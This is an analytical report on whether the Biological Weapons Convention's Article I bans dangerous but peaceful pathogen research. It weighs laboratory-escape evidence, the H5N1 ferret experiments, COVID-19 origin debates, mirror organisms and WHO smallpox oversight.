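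### How often germs escape

American laboratories filed 639 reports of possible releases with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) between 2004 and 2010. Eleven of the reports involved infected workers, including the four in the calculation above. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* notes that none of these workers died or infected anyone else. Fouchier could fairly cite this as evidence that laboratory infections seldom spread.

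Laboratory accidents sometimes infect people. In 2004 researchers caught SARS at a virology institute in Beijing, and the disease spread to other people and killed one researcher's mother. Lipsitch and Inglesby also list infections in or from high-containment laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and Britain. Official counts probably miss some cases, because many laboratories do not routinely test their staff for infections that cause no symptoms.

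Different records also give very different infection rates. In the high-containment laboratories of one NIH institute, workers caught three infections in 634,500 hours between 1982 and 2003, or about one for every 100 years of full-time work. Fouchier estimated one infection for every 700,000 worker-years, before allowing for vaccines and drugs. He counted everyone with permission to enter a laboratory, however little time they spent inside, which makes the work look safer than it is.

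In 2014 some of the best-equipped American laboratories made serious mistakes. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes live anthrax that staff had shipped believing it was dead, and forgotten vials of smallpox that should have been destroyed or removed 35 years earlier. Scientists had also contaminated a mild bird flu with H5N1. In that case and two others at the CDC, staff took dangerous material out of high containment because they thought it was safe, a kind of accident that Fouchier's calculation leaves out.

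In 1977 a flu strain that had not circulated for about two decades reappeared and spread around the world, and some scientists blame a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Fouchier replies that nobody knows what happened, and that laboratories of the time used little containment. He is right that we can learn little from this case about modern high-containment laboratories. But if people did reintroduce the virus, an accident in flu research has already caused a pandemic.

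### The origin of COVID-19

Nobody has established whether the COVID-19 pandemic began in a laboratory. If it did, it would be by far the largest case on this list. The first known outbreak was in the Chinese city of Wuhan in December 2019. The virus may have passed to people from an animal, or it may have escaped in an accident at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied related bat viruses.

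The World Health Organization's advisory group of 27 experts reported in June 2025 that the weight of the available evidence suggests SARS-CoV-2 came from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. But WHO (2025) also said that all hypotheses must stay open, because China had not shared early viral sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about safety in the city's laboratories. The group had not seen other governments' intelligence reports either, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*.

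American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released a heavily redacted memo from January 2025, which a campaign group had sued to obtain, along with a letter explaining the deletions (ODNI, 2026). U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* reports that the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory origin, while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural one. The CIA had only "low confidence" in its view and considered both explanations plausible, according to a statement quoted by CBS News.

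The White House goes further than the agencies. Its web page *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory accident as the true origin of COVID-19. ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) includes a statement that American-funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan is "now widely viewed as the source" of the pandemic. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* says that statement went beyond what the documents released with it appear to show.

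A leak would not by itself mean that scientists had enhanced the virus, since a researcher could catch a natural one while collecting samples from bats. Al Jazeera's *البيت الأبيض يكشف خيوطا جديدة عن انتشار فيروس كورونا* (August 2026) sets the White House's arguments against the contrary evidence. It cites an assessment, declassified in 2023, in which nearly all the agencies judged that nobody had genetically engineered the virus, and all of them rejected the idea that it was a weapon. The assessment found that some of the institute's researchers had probably taken too few precautions at times, but found no direct evidence that the institute had held the virus, or a close enough ancestor, before the pandemic. The evidence for an animal origin is also incomplete. Some genetic studies point to at least two separate jumps from animals to people and to a Wuhan market as an early centre of infection,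 but WHO could not confirm that the first human case occurred there.

COVID-19 therefore cannot yet count as a laboratory escape or as proof that laboratories are safe. It does show how much damage a new respiratory virus can do, whatever its origin. The risk calculation depends on that damage, which nobody can estimate from laboratory records.

### Could safer work bring the same benefits?

Public health agencies say they have used the results of the ferret experiments. CDC scientists reported that they sent teams to Cambodia after H5N1 samples from there turned out to carry markers identified in the studies. They also used such markers to judge the threat from another bird flu, H7N9.

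That shows the findings influenced decisions, but not that the decisions were better. Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that nobody knows whether the viruses selected this way were more dangerous than average. The same genetic change can have different effects in different flu strains, and the virus behind the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the best-known warning markers. An agency that relied on that marker could have dismissed the virus and watched the wrong one.

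Belser, Barclay and colleagues defend ferret research on broader grounds in *Ferrets as Models for Influenza Virus Transmission Studies and Pandemic Risk Assessments*. They note that the CDC and WHO both consider how well a virus spreads between ferrets when they assess its pandemic risk. Scientists can run this test on a virus taken from a sick bird or patient, without making it more dangerous. The 2014 funding pause generally allowed such tests. The tests are useful, but their usefulness does little to justify creating an enhanced virus.

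The case for enhancement is stronger when researchers want to know what a natural virus might become. Critics concede that the 2011 experiments proved, more directly than any safer method could, that H5N1 could gain the ability to spread between ferrets. It is less clear what this means for people. *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* addresses doubts about how accurately ferret results predict human spread. Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no effect of the experiments on governments' preparations for H5N1, and some countries had been stockpiling vaccines against it beforehand.

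Fouchier's defence of his laboratory's safety also weakens his case for the benefits. He argued in 2015 that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well between people, and that none of the ferrets infected through the air had died. Only six ferrets were infected that way, too few to rule out a death rate as high as 46 per cent. Suppose he is right, and three out of four such viruses would be fairly harmless to humans. The danger from creating them would fall by three quarters, which would still leave a large risk on the critics' figures. But three out of four viruses that surveillance teams flagged for the same traits would also be fairly harmless. Lipsitch and Inglesby use this example to argue that his point reduces the benefits more than the risk.

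They also want funders to compare the experiments with other uses of the same money, such as wider surveillance, better vaccines or safer basic research. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, base a similar demand on the Nuremberg Code, the rules for medical experiments that judges set out after the trial of Nazi doctors. The code allows risks to human life only when the benefits are large enough and no safer method could provide them. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, points out that the code was written for experiments on human subjects, but Lipsitch and his co-authors think its reasoning applies here too. A virus that escaped from a flu laboratory could infect people outside it who never agreed to take part.

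On this evidence, the benefits look real but modest. An experiment that answers a question nothing else can answer has scientific value, even if health agencies cannot yet use the result. But it is much harder to show that this value justifies even a small risk of a pandemic when similar spending on vaccines carries almost no such risk.

### Applying Article I

The two groups had a peaceful purpose of the kind Article I allows, and even critics who thought the work reckless did not accuse them of wanting a weapon. Studying infection in a small number of ferrets also takes very little virus, so the quantity was consistent with that purpose.

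Justifying the type of agent takes more than a sincere belief. The researchers wanted to know whether H5N1 could become able to spread between mammals, and making such a virus was a direct way to find out. The type of agent is therefore justified too, although critics might say that a virus has no justification if safer research could bring the same health benefits.

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate that a year of this work in one laboratory could kill more than a million people on average, while Fouchier puts the expected number of deaths close to zero. A government applying the ordinary reading of Article I would not need to know which estimate is right, because neither changes the researchers' purpose or the small amount of virus they kept.

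## The argument that Article I already covers the most dangerous experiments

Some lawyers and arms control specialists think a government should have to consider how dangerous an experiment is before it can call the work justified. On their view, Article I already bans the creation of the most dangerous pathogens, even by a laboratory that honestly wants to prevent disease. The argument needs four premises:

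1. Article I bans an agent unless a peaceful purpose justifies its type, however little of it anyone holds.
2. A justification is a reason that other people can examine and reject, so a sincere aim is not enough.
3. A reason justifies making an agent only if the expected benefit is worth the danger.
4. Some enhanced pathogens could kill millions of people, and creating them brings too little benefit to be worth that danger.

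If all four claims are true, Article I bans those pathogens. The treaty's wording supports requiring a justification for each type, and it fairly well supports the claim that sincerity is not enough. The claim about benefits and dangers is a scientific judgement, which critics of the H5N1 experiments accept and Fouchier rejects. Most of the legal difficulty comes from the claim that a justification involves weighing benefit against danger. People who make the argument often leave that claim out, but the conclusion does not follow without it, because an agent can be very dangerous and still have a peaceful use.

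### Raxter's loophole

In *A Dangerous Loophole* (Raxter, 2021), Lena Raxter argues that the plain words of Article I are not enough. She points out that it prohibits only agents with "no justification". A state can therefore defend almost any agent by naming some justification, however minor.

She tries to close this loophole by arguing that the law has developed since 1972. Countries around the world have adopted biosafety and biosecurity rules, and she examines how this practice affects the meaning of Article I. She also relies on evolutive interpretation, which reads a treaty's words in light of how their meaning has developed over time. She concludes that Article I now deals better with potentially deadly research than its ordinary meaning suggests, and she recommends changing enforcement accordingly.

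Milton Leitenberg, Richard Spertzel and James Leonard, who had been the chief American negotiator of the BWC, had raised a related concern in 2004 that American biodefence laboratories might end up developing weapons agents in the name of threat assessment, by making new or altered pathogens to see how dangerous an enemy's could be. Their argument is strongest for secret work at government laboratories, which other countries have reason to distrust. It is a much weaker argument for banning a university flu study published in a journal.

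### The rules for reading a treaty

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, sets out how to interpret a treaty. The reader starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The reader must also consider any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means, and any later practice that shows such an agreement. Drafting history can confirm the result or help when the meaning is still unclear.

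The Vienna Convention took effect in 1980 and does not apply directly to older treaties such as the BWC. This makes little practical difference because, as Raxter notes, the International Court of Justice treats the convention's rules on interpretation as largely customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have joined the convention.

### What a court asked about whales

No court has ruled on what "justification" means in Article I, but the International Court of Justice has decided a similar question about whaling. The international whaling convention lets a country issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan used such permits for a large programme in the Antarctic, and Australia took Japan to court.

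In 2014 the judges ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four. They accepted that the programme could broadly be called scientific research, but did not treat Japan's own view of its purpose as decisive. They asked whether its design and methods were reasonable for its stated aims. Japan planned to kill about 850 minke whales a year and could not properly explain why it needed so many. It had also done little to find out whether it could learn the same things without killing whales.

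This decision supports the premise that a sincere aim is not enough. It also suggests how one government could challenge another's experiment under Article I. If a laboratory could have answered its question with a harmless strain but never considered using one, an outsider could fairly doubt that its purpose required a dangerous strain.

But the judges did not ask whether the research was worth killing the whales. They said it was not their task to settle questions of scientific or whaling policy. A similar test for pathogens would compare the experiment with its aim but would not settle whether the aim was important enough to risk a pandemic. The H5N1 researchers would probably pass, although a critic could ask how seriously they had looked for a safer method.

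### Does a justification have to be worth the danger?

In everyday English, "no justification" often includes a justification that is far too weak. A man who breaks down his neighbour's door to get his football back has a reason, but most people would say he has no justification. He would have one if the house were on fire. Similarly, in the criminal law of many countries, a claim of self-defence fails when the force was far greater than the threat required. If Article I is read this way, Raxter's loophole closes without any change in the meaning of the words.

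This is the best textual argument for including the most dangerous experiments, but the rest of the sentence in Article I counts against it. It requires a justification "for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", which ties the justification to the kind of purpose and does not mention the size of the danger. The French and Russian texts, which refer to what the agents are intended for, leave even less room for weighing benefit against harm. The BWC has no wording that calls for such a comparison, though diplomats can include it when they want to. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, for example, forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be "excessive" compared with the military advantage.

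Supporters can also appeal to the treaty's object and purpose. The preamble's aim of completely excluding biological weapons is a good reason to interpret the peaceful exception narrowly in doubtful cases, but a weaker reason to add a test for accidents. A broad ban is also harder to reconcile with the duty in Article X to share peaceful biology.

A legal test based on risk would also be hard to apply. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates of the risk from one laboratory differ from Fouchier's by a factor of millions, so the same virus would be banned on one set of figures and permitted on the other. The BWC has no body to decide which figures to use, so each government would calculate the risk of its own scientists' work.

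A supporter could reply that courts often decide cases on uncertain evidence, and that the ban could be limited to pathogens whose danger clearly exceeds any likely benefit. That limit would make the test more workable, but it would exclude much of the disputed research, because experts disagree about whether the danger is clear. The narrower ban would also still have no basis in the treaty's ordinary meaning.

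### Has the meaning changed since 1972?

International courts sometimes find that the meaning of a treaty has developed. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica the right to navigate the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua, for purposes of commerce. Nicaragua argued that "commerce" meant only trade in goods, as it would have in 1858. In 2009 the International Court of Justice held that the right also covers carrying tourists. The parties had used a general word in a treaty with no end date, so the court presumed they intended the word's meaning to develop.

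The BWC also has no end date, and "biological agents" is a general term that can easily include organisms nobody could have made in 1972. However, the judges in the river case applied the same rule to a new kind of commerce, whereas Raxter's argument requires changing the rule itself, from whether an agent has a peaceful purpose to whether that purpose is worth the risk. It is hard to see when "justification" acquired that new meaning.

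Her evidence from national biosafety rules has a different weakness. Later practice helps to interpret a treaty only if it shows that the parties agree on what the treaty means, a condition the UN's International Law Commission set out in a 2018 study. Countries regulate laboratories to protect workers and the public, and they would need to do so even without the BWC. Many of these rules also set out how scientists should work with dangerous pathogens. A government that issues a permit for such work, with conditions about air filters and training, can hardly believe that the treaty forbids it.

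A new reading of Article I would need the agreement of all 189 states parties, even if most of them already followed it in practice. Countries can sometimes show agreement by staying silent when circumstances call for a response. In the whaling case, however, the judges refused to treat resolutions by the International Whaling Commission as an agreed interpretation when Japan had not supported them.

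The Review Conferences are the most natural place to look for such an agreement. The 1991 conference declared that experiments releasing harmful germs or toxins into the open air are inconsistent with Article I when they have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Few experiments are more obviously hazardous, but the countries still made compliance depend on purpose.

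Another conference met in December 2011, just as the H5N1 experiments were becoming a worldwide controversy, but it did not declare them a breach. Delegates discussed such research at later meetings, mainly as a problem of national oversight. Their silence about Article I is only modest evidence against a stricter reading, since diplomats rarely accuse friendly countries in public, but it makes it difficult to claim that countries had already agreed on one.

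### What governments have complained about

The BWC has two formal procedures for complaints. Under Article V, countries can call a consultative meeting to discuss a problem with the treaty. Under Article VI, a country can ask the UN Security Council to investigate a suspected breach.

In 1997, Cuba became the first country to call a formal consultative meeting, over its accusation about the crop-eating insect. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Calls Meeting of Biological Weapons Convention*, 75 states parties attended, and the meeting ended without establishing a "direct causal link" between the alleged attack and the infestation. Cuba's complaint was about hostile use, so it did not test the limits of peaceful research.

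Russia called the next meeting in June 2022, four months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and asked about Ukrainian laboratories that had received American money. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) traces the laboratories' projects to a 2005 agreement between the U.S. Department of Defense and Ukraine's health ministry. The United States and Ukraine said the cooperation was for public health and for keeping dangerous germs secure.

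The meeting opened in Geneva on 26 August and finished on 9 September. Its official report (BWC Formal Consultative Meeting, 2022) records that countries reached no consensus on the outcome. No other government joined Russia in formally accusing the United States or Ukraine of a breach. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia’s alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters* counted eight countries that gave Russia limited support and more than five times as many that rejected its claims.

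Russia then made the treaty's first Article VI complaint. In a letter of 24 October, it told the Security Council that the two countries had not given the "necessary explanations", according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022). It proposed a commission of all fifteen Council members, which would report by 30 November. When the Council voted on 2 November, only Russia and China were in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained, according to the United Nations (2022). The resolution needed nine votes to pass, and the three countries that opposed it could also have vetoed it.

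Russia wanted the Review Conference that winter to mention the need for further investigation. The Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch* reports that the dispute affected the deliberations. The conference created the Working Group but did not adopt the usual declaration interpreting the treaty article by article.

Russia alleged that the peaceful purpose was false. Lentzos reports in *Biological weapon allegations* that Russia asked for an investigation of "military biological activities in Ukraine", and that Council members did not find its evidence convincing. Russia has continued to make this kind of accusation. According to the news agency Interfax, foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said on 23 September 2026 that some countries carry out military biological work abroad under the pretext of peaceful cooperation. If Russia believed that research could breach Article I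 despite a genuine peaceful purpose, it could have made that simpler argument without having to prove a pretext.

The United States also publishes its own assessments of other countries' compliance. In recent ones, it has raised concerns about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutes because the research could be useful for weapons.

### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his H5N1 paper to *Science*. European Union rules restrict the export of goods and technical knowledge with both civilian and military uses, and the government decided that the paper contained such knowledge. Fouchier applied under protest and received a licence in April 2012.

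His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the requirement in court, citing the rules' exceptions for basic scientific research and for information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem sided with the government, ruling that neither exception covered the paper. An appeal court in Amsterdam set that judgment aside in 2015 on the procedural ground that the medical centre had already obtained its licence and had no remaining interest in the case. The appeal judges did not settle whether scientists need permission to publish such work.

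The case shows that a state can use rules against the spread of weapons to control peaceful research. But it is evidence against the claim that Article I banned the virus. Article III of the BWC forbids countries to transfer banned agents to anyone or help anyone make them. If the Dutch government had thought the virus was banned, it would have had to stop the project and refuse the licence. Instead it let the laboratory keep the virus and send the paper to an American journal.

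### "Man-made pathogens" at the United Nations

President Trump came closest to linking enhancement research to a breach of the treaty in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025. He blamed "reckless experiments overseas" for the COVID-19 pandemic, although nobody has established its origin. He then said that many countries were continuing "extremely risky research into bio-weapons and man-made pathogens" and announced an American-led effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system.

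Trump did not name a country, mention Article I or say that research with a peaceful purpose could violate the treaty. He referred to weapons and man-made pathogens in the same sentence without explaining how the law treats either, and someone could hear this as a claim that creating dangerous pathogens is a violation. The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a critical account by a longtime observer of BWC meetings.

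In the official follow-up, a statement to a General Assembly committee on 22 October, the United States (2025) said that some countries and non-state actors were pursuing biological weapons, and that AI and other modern tools could strengthen the treaty. The statement did not mention man-made pathogens or gain-of-function research.

On 15 December the American delegation held a lunchtime event in Geneva, advertised as *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (United States, 2025). Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that risky biological research had probably caused the pandemic. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, screen DNA orders and flag potentially problematic research. The Trench criticizes him for mentioning verification only at the end and not connecting it with AI. The United States submitted no working paper on the proposal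 to that month's Working Group session.

Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, was more hopeful. He agreed that AI could not solve verification on its own, but thought other countries should use the president's interest to advance negotiations. Russia had even called the proposal "brilliant". His advice was about gaining American support for the treaty, which would be valuable whatever Article I says about research. But better verification would not settle which peaceful experiments, if any, the treaty forbids.

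No state party appears to have formally claimed that openly peaceful enhancement work breaches Article I. Of the two countries that used the treaty's complaint procedures, one alleged a hostile attack and the other a disguised military programme. Trump's speech is the closest to an exception, but it was a political warning without a legal claim.

### Mirror organisms

The argument for a ban is most persuasive when an experiment is extremely dangerous and offers almost no benefit. Many scientists think creating mirror organisms fits this description.

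Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form for each of its main building blocks. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and scientists who have studied the question think it would take at least a decade.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could be an unprecedented danger. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. In the worst case, mirror bacteria could spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The group, which included scientists who had once hoped to make mirror cells, recommended that nobody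 create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence shows they would be safe.

Some researchers think the warning is premature. They point out that the organism it describes does not exist and might not survive outside a laboratory, because it could struggle to find food it can use. They also worry that governments will restrict work on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. These molecules could make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. The scientists who gave the warning also want most of that work to continue, so the two sides mainly disagree about how close research should be allowed to get to a living mirror cell.

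Article I applies to artificial agents, so it would cover a mirror bacterium, but whether it would ban one depends on the purpose. A company might want to use mirror bacteria to make mirror medicines cheaply. Chemists can already make many mirror molecules without a living organism, so a foreign government could argue that the company does not need the bacteria. The company could answer that chemical production is too expensive for the larger molecules. If that were true, the company's purpose would be peaceful and the bacteria would serve it.

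A university laboratory might want to make a mirror cell to learn whether life could have begun with mirror-image molecules. The aim is peaceful, and the experiment requires this type of organism because chemical manufacturing can't replace the cell. Under the ordinary reading, Article I would probably allow the experiment, even if nearly every biologist thought it reckless.

That result is a strong reason to want a different rule. It comes close to justifying the claim that "no justification" must sometimes mean "no adequate justification", since otherwise a treaty made for the sake of all mankind would permit an experiment that might endanger all mankind. But this is an argument about what the treaty ought to say. Article I as written does not make danger the test, however great the danger, so a government that wants to prevent mirror organisms would be unwise to rely on it alone. The American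 policy of July 2026 mentions mirror organisms explicitly.

The law may also be easiest to change for mirror organisms, because no laboratory has one, no company earns money from one, and many of the scientists best able to make one have asked others not to. Countries that disagree about flu research could still agree about mirror organisms.

### What could change the answer

The clearest way to ban such experiments is to amend the treaty. Article XI lets any state party propose an amendment, which takes effect once a majority of the 189 members, or 95 countries, accepts it. But an amendment binds only the countries that accept it, so a government that wanted to continue the research could refuse. Members have never amended the BWC, and even Iran's 1996 proposal to add an explicit ban on using biological weapons did not succeed.

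The alternative is for countries to agree on an interpretation of Article I at the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. The Vienna Convention would require anyone interpreting the treaty later to take that agreement into account. The conference could declare, for example, that no peaceful purpose justifies creating a mirror organism able to live outside a laboratory. It could also say that a country can justify an enhanced pathogen only if it can show that no safer method would serve its purpose.

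The declaration on mirror organisms would be simpler to apply, because it would cover one well-defined type of agent. The demand for safer methods would apply to more research, including some work on flu, but governments would argue over what counts as an adequate alternative. Countries would have to accept either one as an interpretation of the existing treaty, and a government that disliked it could object that the conference was rewriting Article I without an amendment. Supporters could point to 1996, when countries agreed that using biological weapons would breach Article I even though the article does not mention use.

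Such a statement would need consensus, and the Working Group's recent record is discouraging. In December 2025 it failed to finish its report. Russian procedural objections then caused the annual meeting of states parties to close the day it opened, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) called the progress made at a February 2026 session modest.

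In August 2026 the group moved faster, but delegates argued over wording much less ambitious than a new reading of Article I. One dispute concerned the Tianjin guidelines, voluntary principles to help scientists avoid misuse of their work. The United States wanted to delete the sentence that mentioned them. Iran proposed that the group "take note" of them, and China would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge", according to CBW Events. Countries that cannot easily agree to acknowledge voluntary advice will find it hard to agree on a new legal limit. Iran and Russia have also raised objections in recent sessions, while most delegations support the general direction of the report.

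The draft would still help in one respect, by creating a group to review scientific developments and report to countries every year. The group could examine enhanced pathogens and mirror organisms and give diplomats a common set of facts, though governments would still have to decide what the treaty forbids. A separate working group would continue the talks on compliance and verification. The chair has suggested that the 2027 conference put some of these decisions into effect immediately, because the following Review Conference is not due until 2032.

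The group has one session left, and a meeting of states parties on 14–16 December will then choose the dates of the Review Conference. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that some delegates are already wondering whether a different forum would serve better. Richard Guthrie, who writes these reports, thinks the Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice, partly because it could cover investigations of suspected attacks. But the Protocol bans only use, so it gives countries even less basis than the Convention does for stopping a dangerous experiment in a peaceful laboratory.

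## International rules on dangerous research outside the treaty

If Article I does not ban a dangerous experiment done for peaceful purposes, another international rule might. Most of the rules that could apply deal with how a laboratory handles a pathogen, leave the choice of experiments to scientists and governments, and are not legally binding. International bodies review research for its danger only when it involves the smallpox or rinderpest virus, neither of which still exists outside laboratories.

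### What Article IV asks of governments

Article IV legally requires governments to enforce the ban at home, but it covers only what Article I prohibits. A government must stop a company from making anthrax for a weapon, but Article IV does not require it to stop a flu experiment with a genuine peaceful purpose.

BWC Review Conferences have added advice about laboratories. In 2011, the conference called on countries to adopt laws and other measures to keep biological agents safe and secure in laboratories and during transport. The stated aim was to prevent "unauthorized access to and removal of" the agents. That is a biosecurity aim, and it does not cover accidents such as an authorized researcher infecting herself in the laboratory.

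The same declaration mentions biosafety, but in weaker language. It "notes the value" of implementing "voluntary management standards on biosafety and biosecurity", as appropriate. The 2006 declaration, reprinted in the BWC Seventh Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011), had urged countries to promote training for people with access to dangerous agents, but by 2011 delegates only noted the value of such training.

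The 2016 conference largely repeated the 2011 advice. Nothing has replaced it, because delegates in 2022 could not agree on a text, as CBW Events reported.

A government that ignored this advice would not break the treaty, because noting the value of something does not oblige anyone to do it. But the advice would not stop a dangerous experiment even if every government followed it. Biosafety standards usually set precautions to match the work a laboratory plans to do. Inspectors at Fouchier's laboratory would have checked the airtight cabinets, the locks and the staff's training, and if these were good enough, the ferret experiments could have gone ahead. A risk assessment can also conclude that no precaution is good enough, but the laboratory or its own government makes that decision.

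UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, imposes a stronger duty and binds all UN members, including the eight that have not joined the BWC. They must outlaw the making or acquiring of biological weapons by terrorists and other private groups, and they must secure and account for materials that could go into such weapons. A country can do all this by passing a criminal law, securing its materials and checking who has access to them, without examining what its own scientists are making for peaceful purposes.

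### The World Health Organization's guidance

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a more direct interest in laboratory accidents. Its governing body, the World Health Assembly, first passed a resolution on laboratory biosafety in 2005, after several researchers had caught SARS at work. WHO also publishes a biosafety manual that laboratories worldwide use. The latest edition had about 350,000 downloads by January 2025, according to a WHO progress report. In the manual, WHO advises laboratories to assess the risk of each procedure and choose precautions that fit it.

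In 2024 the Assembly adopted a broader resolution by consensus. According to the IFBA, an international federation of biosafety associations, the resolution covers both accidental and deliberate releases, and the Assembly asked countries to include these risks in their national plans. It also called for stronger legislation, better training and safer buildings, and asked WHO to develop global baseline standards. That June, WHO published guidance on laboratory biosecurity, which discusses the genetic engineering of certain pathogens and proposes a model for national regulation.

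This work addresses weaknesses that WHO's members reported when it surveyed them about the resolution: too little money in poorer countries, a lack of common standards and inadequate oversight of research. Better national rules would probably prevent some accidents, but the Assembly did not name any experiment that countries should not allow.

The resolution is also only a recommendation. WHO's constitution lets the Assembly make binding rules by adopting either a treaty, which binds the countries that ratify it, or regulations on certain health subjects, which bind every member that does not opt out in time. The International Health Regulations, which are of the second kind, require governments to report dangerous outbreaks whatever their source. They would apply to a virus that escaped from a laboratory, but only once people had begun to fall ill.

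### The Pandemic Agreement

The Assembly adopted a treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025. Its article on prevention includes laboratory safety among the measures countries should strengthen, as far as their means and circumstances allow. The agreement does not ban enhancement research or give WHO a veto over experiments. It also states that WHO's staff gain no power to dictate national laws or policies.

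The agreement is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign it until they have finished an annex on sharing pathogens and the vaccines, tests and drugs that result from them. At least 60 countries must then join before it takes effect, which could take years (Greenup and Morich, *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*, 2025). In July 2026 the negotiators agreed that they needed more time, and they now aim to present the annex to the Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

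Meanwhile the World Health Assembly (2025) has urged countries to take "all appropriate measures" to further the agreement's aims. This leaves each government to decide what is appropriate. The United States, which funded both 2011 ferret projects, stopped taking part in the negotiations in early 2025, when it announced it was leaving WHO.

The annex also matters for laboratory safety. It would speed up the exchange of pathogens that could cause a pandemic, so that countries can develop tests and vaccines sooner, but this may put dangerous samples in more laboratories.

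### How smallpox research works

Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in 1980. By then WHO had been asking laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over. More than 70 laboratories had held the virus in the mid-1970s, and Janet Parker's death from smallpox in Birmingham in 1978 gave those that still had it a strong reason to part with it. By 1984 only two official collections remained. They are now at the CDC in Atlanta and at VECTOR, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk.

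Research on the virus at these two laboratories is subject to international oversight, even when the aim is to develop a medicine. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, an international committee has overseen all research with live smallpox virus (variola) since 1999. A scientific subcommittee examines the research proposals. Proposals for new work can be rare. WHO recorded in 2014 that every live-virus proposal the subcommittee had approved for 2013–14 was a request to extend existing work.

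The international committee routinely asks whether smallpox research needs the live virus at all, so a peaceful purpose is not enough to justify using it. By 2019 the committee had concluded that developing safer vaccines did not require live virus beyond the studies it had already approved. In November 2024 it supported further work on rapid tests for smallpox but recommended keeping the use of live virus for this to a minimum. Lipsitch and Galvani wanted funders to ask much the same question about enhanced flu viruses.

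Changing the smallpox virus requires more scrutiny. In 2004 the committee considered a proposal to alter it so that researchers could test drugs faster. The chair said this would also reduce the time staff had to spend near live virus. The committee recommended allowing the change under strict conditions but could not give final permission. It referred the question of genetic engineering to a biosafety group and then to another committee for "final adjudication" (WHO, 2004). Miller, in *7 recommendations on smallpox*, reported that the proposal and at least six others still needed WHO's approval. The scientists who wanted to make H5N1 spread between ferrets had an equally peaceful aim but needed no international permission.

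Under WHO's recommendations, no laboratory except the two repositories may hold more than a fifth of the virus's genetic material, and nobody may try to recreate the virus from synthetic DNA. WHO revised these recommendations after consulting experts on synthetic biology, according to its *Preparedness in the event of a smallpox outbreak* (2017).

WHO's rule comes close to a hazard test. A scientist who recreated smallpox to develop a better vaccine would probably have a defence under Article I of the BWC, but she would still violate WHO's rule.

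### Resolutions that countries can ignore

The smallpox rules rest on World Health Assembly resolutions and WHO recommendations, which do not bind governments as a treaty does. WHO's inspectors cannot enter the laboratories in Atlanta or at VECTOR unless the host government lets them in.

The Assembly has already given way to the two countries that hold the virus. In 1996 it recommended destroying the remaining stocks in June 1999. The United States and Russia wanted to keep them for research, and a month before the deadline the Assembly agreed to a delay, which it has extended ever since. The People's Health Movement, a network of health campaigners, has repeatedly called for destroying the stocks, but in 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping them. It plans to review the question by 2029.

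Even so, both governments have accepted outside inspection for decades. In 2007 the Assembly asked WHO to inspect the repositories every two years and to publish the reports after removing sensitive details. The schedule has slipped, and WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no visit to either laboratory between May 2019 and May 2022. But inspectors went to VECTOR in September 2023, during the war in Ukraine. They went to Atlanta in 2024 and again in April 2026, three months after the date the United States says it left WHO. WHO found nothing there that needed immediate correction but asked for a plan for further improvements.

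A rule without legal force can therefore work when the countries concerned want it to. The United States and Russia each want to know that the other is handling the virus safely, and inspections are a small burden in return for keeping their own stocks. A government that wanted to hide something could not be expected to cooperate in the same way, and WHO inspects only the virus that a country declares. The Soviet Union turned smallpox into a weapon after eradication, while it was the official guardian of one of the two collections.

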